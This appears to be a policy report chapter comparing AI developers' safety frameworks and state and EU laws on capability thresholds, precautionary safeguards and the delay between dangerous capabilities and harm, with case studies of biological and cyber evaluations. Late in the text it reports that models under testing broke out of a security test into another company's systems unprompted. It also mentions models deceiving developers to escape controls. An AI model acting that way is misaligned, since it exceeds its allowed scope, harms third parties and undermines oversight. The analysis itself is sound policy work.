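Some proposals would regulate the speed of research directly. The outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement separately from risk assessment. Amodei heads Anthropic, which is drafting its own policy on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A speed limit would not require anyone to predict when harm will occur, but regulators would need an agreed way to measure progress.

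### Where the likelihood of harm comes in

Google considers the likelihood of harm mainly after it has judged a model's capability. It treats a model that has reached none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. If the number of attackers grew while a model stayed just below a level, the levels alone would give Google no reason to change its decision, although it also monitors incidents after release.

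Once a model has reached a level for misuse, Google staff estimate the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. Google requires this estimate only before releasing the model outside the company. Staff consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what other public models can do, and the "historical incidence and severity of related events". The more people they expect to attempt misuse based on that record, the stronger the safeguards have to be. The record is evidence about N, the number of attempts per year, but a low count of past events may mean only that a capability is too new for anyone to have misused it.

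Anthropic judges harm in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned AI into separate, numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and others are about how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe. A critic can therefore reject the capability claim and still accept that the safeguards would probably work.

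OpenAI ties its safeguards to access. A model with High capability needs them before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also organises safeguards by stage of access. The company isolates models during research, monitors their behaviour when staff use them, and protects against misuse once customers have access.

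### Laws and their deadlines

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds based on computing power, capability and risk. California and New York use computing power to determine which companies their laws on dangerous capabilities cover. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and explain the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The statute defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The word "foreseeable" sets no time limit, so a risk that would take ten years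 to materialise could qualify.

Developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. These duties apply even if nothing has gone wrong.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. No other deadline in the statute depends on how near the harm is, and this one applies only after an incident. If tests show that a new model can design a pathogen, the developer has found a dangerous capability but has not had a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour limit does not apply.

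California also requires an incident report when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This applies even if no injury or other harm has occurred, because the deception is evidence of what the model might do next.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the amended act also appears to include a 24-hour rule for imminent danger. As in California, the deadline is triggered by an event, not a test score. In the bill the legislature first passed in June 2025, reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights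 if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

The EU code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when they learn of the incident and their model's involvement. They also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, in numbers or in words. The code covers capability forecasts, harm estimates and reports of actual harm under separate headings.

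Companies keep these legal duties separate from their own policies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for threats such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses SB 53's numerical definition in a separate document. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law without posing one in Anthropic's sense.

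### The clauses side by side

| Text | Present capability | Future capability | Likelihood or nearness of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Help with known and new weapons; ability and access to commit sabotage; full replacement of research staff | "Expect" double the rate of progress; "will imminently develop" a highly capable model | Overall risk judged in reports every three to six months |
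| OpenAI, version 2 | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement | No counterpart to Google's alert thresholds | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
| Google, version 3.1 | Critical levels, and lower "tracked" levels for less severe harm | Alert thresholds | Residual risk, including the past incidence of related events |
| California, SB 53 | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | No required estimate of when a capability will arrive | Incidents within 15 days; imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours |
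| New York, RAISE Act | Follows California's approach | No required estimate of when a capability will arrive | Incidents within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers defined by capability | Estimate of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Probability and severity of each risk; incidents within 2 to 15 days |

### Blurred wording and vague thresholds

The wording is least clear where a company defines a capability by its consequences. Google describes its critical levels as those at which, "absent mitigation measures", models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". This is a claim about what a model could lead to without safeguards, though a quick reader could take it to mean that harm has become more likely this year.

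Google's levels for weapons and cyberattacks have a more serious problem. They require "additional expected harm at severe scale", but expected harm depends on the period it covers, and Google does not specify one. Ten attempts a year produce five times as much expected harm over five years as over one year. Testers therefore cannot apply the definition literally, and in practice they measure capability with evaluations based on particular threat scenarios. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar problem, because it includes cyber risks that can arise when a model significantly lowers "the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This criterion combines a fact about the model with a prediction about how many people will become attackers.

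The word "may" is also ambiguous. When OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, it was unsure about a model it already had. When Google writes that a level "may be reached", it is predicting the ability of a later model. When it writes that a model "may pose" a risk, it means that harm is possible. The companies could express these meanings more precisely by writing "we have not finished testing", "we expect to reach this level before the next assessment", and "without safeguards, this model would help an attacker succeed", respectively.

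Some of the confusion comes from readers. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. "Imminently" described the arrival of faster progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that on reaching the threshold, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, including keeping logs of all critical development work and improving security. The news briefing Ghosts in the Machine (2026) ran the story under the headline "We May Imminently Cross Our Own Red Line", though it also reported that no current model had crossed the threshold. Most people understand a red line as a limit that nobody should cross or a point at which disaster follows, and Anthropic's threshold is neither.

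A threshold can separate capability from harm and still be too vague to use. Google doesn't specify how much faster than "historical rates" counts as substantial. Anthropic sets a threshold of 2, but Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures. With a result this close, whether the threshold has been crossed depends on how one measures progress and chooses the baseline. The response to crossing a threshold can also be vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for a Critical model. The company had a Critical model sixteen months later.

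Outside scoring suggests that this weakness is general. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The main gaps included the lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and of capability thresholds at which a company would pause development. The scores apply to the 2025 versions, before Anthropic and Google revised theirs, and low scores partly reflect standards that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop. The missing limits matter for timing as well as severity, because a company that set a numerical limit on risk would have to state the period it covers.

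## Acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A developer can test a model at length and still not know whether it has reached a capability threshold. *Precautionary activation* means applying the threshold's safeguards anyway, because the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached it. Anthropic did this in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, both mainly out of concern about biological weapons. OpenAI did it again in August 2026 because of Astra's ability to break into computers.

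A developer that activates safeguards as a precaution is making a weaker claim than one that warns of a dangerous capability. It claims only that its tests no longer rule the capability out, which can be true of a harmless model. For instance, the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no large benefit for novices, but this does not show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to say beforehand that they could not rule out such a benefit.

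Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below one. Without the second condition, a company could have used its own uncertainty as a reason not to strengthen safeguards.

### Why tests stop settling the question

Quick tests are much better at ruling a capability out than at proving it. A model that can't spot the mistake in a standard laboratory protocol probably can't guide a novice through making a virus. But a model that spots it may still be unable to guide anyone, because the work takes many other skills.

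Suppose a tester thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and believes every dangerous model would pass a certain test. If only 10 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the tester's estimate to 71 percent, and a fail rules the danger out. If models later improve in general, so that 90 percent of harmless ones pass too, testers call the test saturated. A pass then raises the estimate only from 20 to 22 percent, and hardly any model fails.

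This can happen within months. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that the company's models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, a kind of hacking contest, rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because it was saturated.

Safety training also makes scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 60 questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons. The threshold is an expert score of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it refused many of the questions. Its score would be 90 percent if every refusal counted as a correct answer, so its true score could be above or below the threshold.

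Slower and more realistic tests, such as the laboratory trial with novices, usually end after more capable models have come out.

### Biological weapons, May 2025 to February 2026

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below that threshold not to need them. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to use the safeguards on its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted them ready early and expected to need practice running them.

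Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on several of those tasks. Some outside testers reported that its behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out alongside Opus 4, had improved only modestly and kept the weaker safeguards.

For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. It paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that work on almost any question. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. These limits would slow a thief because the weights are a very large file. Anthropic said it might withdraw the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus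 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI's evidence about ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out long tasks, was more mixed. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) reports that the agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It was the best of OpenAI's models at finding errors in published protocols, but worse than the median expert. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, and it answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who spent three to five hours each with the agent thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

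A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway. It reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several gains can together cross a threshold even if each looks minor. A company that compares each new model only with the last one might never see a step large enough to act on. But the same reasoning could justify a High rating for almost any model if OpenAI had no separate reason to think the earlier ones were close to the threshold.

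Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the company couldn't be sure about the agent's abilities but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit NTI, presents OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers.

By February 2026 Anthropic was calling this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model posed little risk. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous.

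### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI began testing Astra's hacking abilities in earnest in early August 2026. Over the next four weeks its judgment of the model became firmer.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgment | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Moved testing into isolated environments, monitored all use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
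| 18 August | Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and many other workloads paused |
| 1 September | Astra "meets" the threshold | Announced that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August, and that access to the strongest hacking abilities would be limited |
| 3 September | Astra is Critical | Released the model with added safeguards |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached the first of these judgments only the night before. It gives no test scores, but says that preliminary evaluations and expert assessments were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, and that further testing would follow.

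The uncertainty about Astra caused only part of the delay. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its tests broke into another company's systems. The precaution also required new monitoring, which OpenAI estimated used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

The firmer judgment of 1 September was based on several tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The score may be inflated, because Astra's training data could have included those flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's previous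 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both widely used and hardened against intruders. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of the browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

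Irregular, an outside security lab, got a less clear result. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold by breaking into "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and the system card describes two such successes in detail, so rating Astra Critical still involved some judgment. Test conditions may partly explain the different results, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet.

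Before the release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist misuse better. In a test of hacking-related jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised, and it warned customers that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A small group of testers got the most advanced hacking abilities first. Approved defenders were to get them next through Daybreak Blue, an access tier that removes some of the usual screening for authorised defensive work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

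The posts of 7 August and 1 September give no date, period or probability for harm. On 27 August, OpenAI did make a loose forecast of harm, in an open letter with Anthropic and more than 100 other companies. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. The signatories based this forecast on the progress of models around the world and did not mention Astra, so it could come true even if nobody misused Astra.

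### How the news reported it

Journalists mostly kept the hedges, but some dropped them in headlines or later stories. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the first report on Astra, repeated the words "cannot rule out". Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities" in testing. OpenAI did not claim that until September. The statement turned out to be right, but there was no public evidence for it on 10 August.

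SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) has an accurate headline but later states that OpenAI hadn't specified which of its two criteria Astra had met, as though the model had met at least one.

A similar slip occurred with ChatGPT agent. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), states as fact what the article's first sentence presents as a possibility. The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* relayed a TIME report that evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had said that it could not rule this out. The two claims are logically close, but "found" suggests that the testers discovered a capability, when they had failed to rule one out.

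Some reports also got the level wrong. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* correctly reported that Anthropic had not shown a need for the ASL-3 safeguards, but it called them the company's highest tier. Anthropic's policy had a stricter tier, ASL-4, which the company had ruled out needing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, wrote that OpenAI's models had neared the "top bar" for biology in June 2025. At that time they were approaching High, the level below Critical.

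When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) called the model a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The rating applied to the model's capability, and OpenAI had said that, with the safeguards in place, the risk of severe harm was low enough for release. A reader who knew only that Astra was called a "critical" risk would find it hard to understand why the company released it two days later.

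### The argument for acting on "cannot rule out"

The argument's first premise is that the model may well have the dangerous capability. Being unable to rule the capability out is not enough by itself to support this, because nobody can rule out every ability of a complex system. Developers also need some positive evidence, and both companies had it. Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks related to weapons, ChatGPT agent followed models that were already near the threshold, and experts who had examined Astra were impressed by its hacking.

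Failing to protect a dangerous model would be much worse than protecting a harmless one. Unneeded safeguards cause needless refusals for some customers and lose the developer money. If a dangerous model goes unprotected, people could die, and the developer may be unable to undo the mistake once someone has stolen the weights or learned how to make a pathogen.

Waiting for a clear answer is also a poor option. Anthropic found that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A company that waited for proof before adding safeguards might therefore sell an unprotected model for months.

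Finally, the safeguards have to be affordable and preferably reversible. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were both.

The earlier rule for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price can include this uncertainty. Let p be the chance that the model has the capability, and let r now be the annual chance of harm that the capability would add. As before, L is the loss, s the share of the added risk that the safeguard removes and k its yearly cost. The safeguard is worth buying if

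p × r × L × s > k

The same $50 million safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk of an outbreak that would do $1 trillion in damage. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that an AI as good as top virologists would raise the annual risk of a large epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. With that value for r, the developer should buy the safeguard if p is above about 4 percent. If the capability added only a hundredth as much risk, the safeguard would not be worth buying even if p were 100 percent.

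The argument therefore requires a rough estimate of how much harm the capability would cause, but not a date for that harm or proof that the model has the capability. It also assumes that the safeguard reduces the harm. If attackers can get the same help from another company's model, s is close to zero.

### A weak case for everyone else

Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help create agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, the company would use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act too. In February 2026 it admitted that this had mostly failed, and that its uncertainty had produced "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

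In principle, the inequality applies to governments as much as to companies, and uncertainty alone is no reason for them to wait. But governments have to impose the burdens of acting on people who may disagree about p. Anthropic can make its own product less convenient based on private tests. Its competitors haven't seen those tests, and they can reasonably suspect a company that asks for rules it already follows. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth, so better evidence might not have been enough to persuade governments to act.

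Precautions also become harder to take as the required safeguards get stricter. Anthropic could implement ASL-3 by itself, but it doubts that any single company could meet the strictest requirements in its earlier policy. It cites RAND's conclusion that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A developer that can't rule out a capability requiring such security has no easy precaution to take. Anthropic has since divided its policy into measures it plans to take regardless of what others do and measures it recommends for the whole industry.

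How long the ambiguity lasts depends partly on the field. OpenAI settled the question about Astra in less than four weeks, because its experts could let the model attack real software in a laboratory and see whether the attack worked. Biology researchers cannot test a model by letting a novice use it to make a dangerous pathogen, so they have to use harmless substitutes and argue about how well these represent the real thing.

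### When every model gets the same alert

Another objection is that precautionary ratings lose their meaning if developers keep issuing them. In August 2025, a month after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and explained the decision in almost the same words. Astra is also rated High as a precaution. It scored above the bar on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those may be saturated. After more than a year of such ratings, outsiders can no longer tell from the rating whether the newest model is more dangerous than the one before.

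An alert that every new model receives is equally likely for dangerous and harmless models, so by Bayes' rule it is not evidence of either. This is a problem for anyone who uses the alert to judge danger, but it matters much less for the safeguards, which block the same requests whether or not the public still pays attention to the rating. OpenAI could even treat precaution as routine, and in late 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity.

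Developers can keep the alerts informative by not issuing them when the evidence allows, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4, and by saying when their judgment has changed. Outsiders learned something new about Astra when the judgment moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets", even though many of the safeguards were already in place. The biology rating has had no such update. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change it, and people would learn more from a result in either direction than from another precautionary High.

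## How long it takes for a capability to lead to harm

The safeguards Anthropic and OpenAI added as a precaution covered only their own models. Other developers can build models with the same capabilities, and some let anyone download them. The time other developers take to do this is part of D, the delay between a dangerous capability and harm. Researchers have measured parts of that delay in months for cyberattacks, but they rely mostly on forecasts for biological weapons.

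### The parts of the delay

*Diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability to people who would misuse it. Those people can get the capability in four main ways. A rival developer may build a similar model and sell access with weaker checks. A developer may release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A thief may copy the original model's weights. Someone with an account may resell access to people the developer would have refused.

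The diffusion lag ends as soon as one of these happens. Attackers then have to learn to use the model, and they need a victim whose defences fail. The whole delay is therefore

D = min(R, O, T, S) + A + B

where R, O, T and S are the times until a rival's copy, an open release, a theft and a resale, A is the time attackers spend learning, and B is the time they take to get past somebody's defences.

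If attackers could get a capability through a rival developer in three months, an open release in six months, theft in two years or resale in one month, the diffusion lag is the shortest of these, one month. It stays at one month even if the developers of open models agree to wait another six months, because resale is still the fastest route. Having several routes also shortens the lag when nobody knows how long each will take. If each of the four routes takes a year on average, independently of the others and at a constant hazard rate, the combined rate is four a year, and attackers get the capability after three months on average.

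Rival developers can catch up with a new capability within weeks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes two of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has seen. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made one and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the other, both in April 2026. But a rival's model helps attackers only if they can use it, and OpenAI has also limited access to some of its models. In November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber would go first to a small number of approved customers.

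Resale can be faster still, since a reseller can pass on a model the day its developer opens it to customers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that attackers in autumn 2026 benefited from "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. (An API is the connection through which customers' software uses a model.)

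Ready-made software shortens the time an attacker needs to learn. The NCSC named six "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through an attack. Security teams originally used such software to test their own defences. A framework searches exhaustively, adjusts immediately after a failed attempt and costs little to run, so its user needs less skill and patience than someone hacking without one.

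Weak defences shorten the last part of the delay. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC found even state-linked hackers often exploit flaws for which the victim has not installed an available fix. The number of fixes is growing quickly. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Each published fix also helps attackers find the flaw it repairs, which makes slow installation more dangerous.

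A model that acts on its own can cause harm without its capability first spreading to other users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. No outsider had access to the models, and the delay between capability and harm was close to zero.

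### How far open models trail the leading ones

The wait for an open model with the same capability is the easiest part of the delay to measure. Researchers give the same tests to open models and to closed ones, which people can use only through the developer, and then compare the release dates of models with similar scores.

AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. One of the networks requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

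Three other groups have made similar comparisons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a figure for hacking from October 2026, and Epoch AI also has one for general ability. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, used 291 offensive hacking tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests of various abilities, some with public questions and some with private ones.

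| Source | Ability tested | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, models from 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public questions | 4–6 months |
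| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private questions | 8–10 months |

Developers can train a model on the questions in public tests, by accident or on purpose, so these tests may make open models look closer to the leaders than they are. The figures also measure the time between releases, but a developer has a capability for some time before releasing it (about a month of serious testing in Astra's case), so the lag from first appearance is somewhat longer. AISI's figures may instead overstate the lag, because its staff made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

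Attackers can partly make up for an older model by letting it use more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The Lyptus study measured the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased that length from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The best models' figure has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the fivefold increase in tokens was equivalent to about ten months of progress.

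Open models make long runs cheap. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. An attacker could run DeepSeek 71 times for the price of one Claude run. If each run had an independent 5 percent chance of success, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. But repeated runs would not help if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

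AISI cautions that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match the jumps of April 2026. The past lag also applies to models developers released in full. Restricting a model may lengthen the lag, because rivals can't study its answers or train on them.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, treats the lag as time to prepare. In 2025, Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, called it an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen society against it. The buffer opens when experts can clearly forecast the capability and closes when the capability is widely available. If F is the time of that forecast, its length is

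(C − F) + diffusion lag

For example, if experts see a capability coming six months before the first model has it, and an open model has it seven months after the first, the buffer is 13 months. To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers keep the most capable models private for longer and that researchers get better at forecasting specific dangers.

Toner wrote the essay to oppose a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious people indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She objects that the cost of reaching a *fixed* level of capability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until inspectors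 have to watch everyone who owns a plot of land. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that real nuclear controls were enormously costly but somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

Toner's suggestions for using the buffer include helping operators of critical infrastructure to rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures keep working after the buffer ends. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, or the harm it does, even if every attacker has the model.

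Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case, the new ability would have no diffusion lag, and only an early forecast could provide time to adapt. She also limits the idea to misuse by people, because she is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that act against human interests.

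The forecast used to mark the start of a buffer can be early or wrong. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. The laboratory trial that summer found no large benefit to novices. If the capability comes later than she expected, the world will have had more time to prepare, but governments may be less willing to fund preparations for a danger that seems more distant.

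### The cyber record from April to December 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the second week of April 2026 and released it only privately. *In the Wake of Anthropic’s Mythos, OpenAI Has a New Cybersecurity Model* reports that Anthropic limited the release because hackers could exploit the model. The company also formed an industry coalition that included competitors such as Google. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified security professionals, according to Expert Insights' *OpenAI Fires Back at Anthropic With A New Agent* (2026).

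If open models trailed Mythos Preview by four to seven months, the lag AISI gives, they would match it between August and November. By Epoch AI's October figure, the best open model, GLM-5.3, is about level with the closed models of March or April. But that comparison uses an overall score, and a model can match Mythos Preview's score without being able to find the same flaws.

On 22 June, the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned of higher cyber risk and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). By 10 July, security researchers claimed to have found the first ransomware campaign carried out from start to finish by an AI agent, Assured's *Weekly Cyber Briefing 10.07.2026* (2026) reports.

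In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named this preparation time in the title of his piece *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that various companies had released open models whose hacking ability was only a few months behind that of the best models, and he expected another open model at the end of the month to speed up the threat considerably. The open letter of 27 August also referred to a "limited window". Its signatories asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident, and governments to pay for defending essential services that lack staff or money.

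On 21 October, OpenAI defined the defender's window as a limited opportunity to give defenders advanced AI before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. It gave no end date. OpenAI also sells some of the tools it wants defenders to use, though that doesn't make its claim wrong.

The measured lag supports the first part of the claim, that advanced capabilities have not yet spread. British officials are more cautious about the second part, that defenders can make good use of their head start. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In its annual report, published on 3 November, the NCSC expects the lasting advantage to remain with defenders, because they control the systems under attack, but says they will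 need direction, investment and discipline to realise it.

Attacks seemed slow to follow. In late September, three months after the Five Eyes warning, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws. Yet on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements don't strictly conflict, because the earlier ones compared exploitation with the number of new flaws, while the later one counted attacks that used AI. But they do suggest that officials took up to 12 weeks to recognise the rise, and that attacks may have been increasing during weeks when reports showed no such rise.

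Many of the attacks in the NCSC's account used a framework called Artex. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups had adopted it. On 5 December, the FBI issued a further warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

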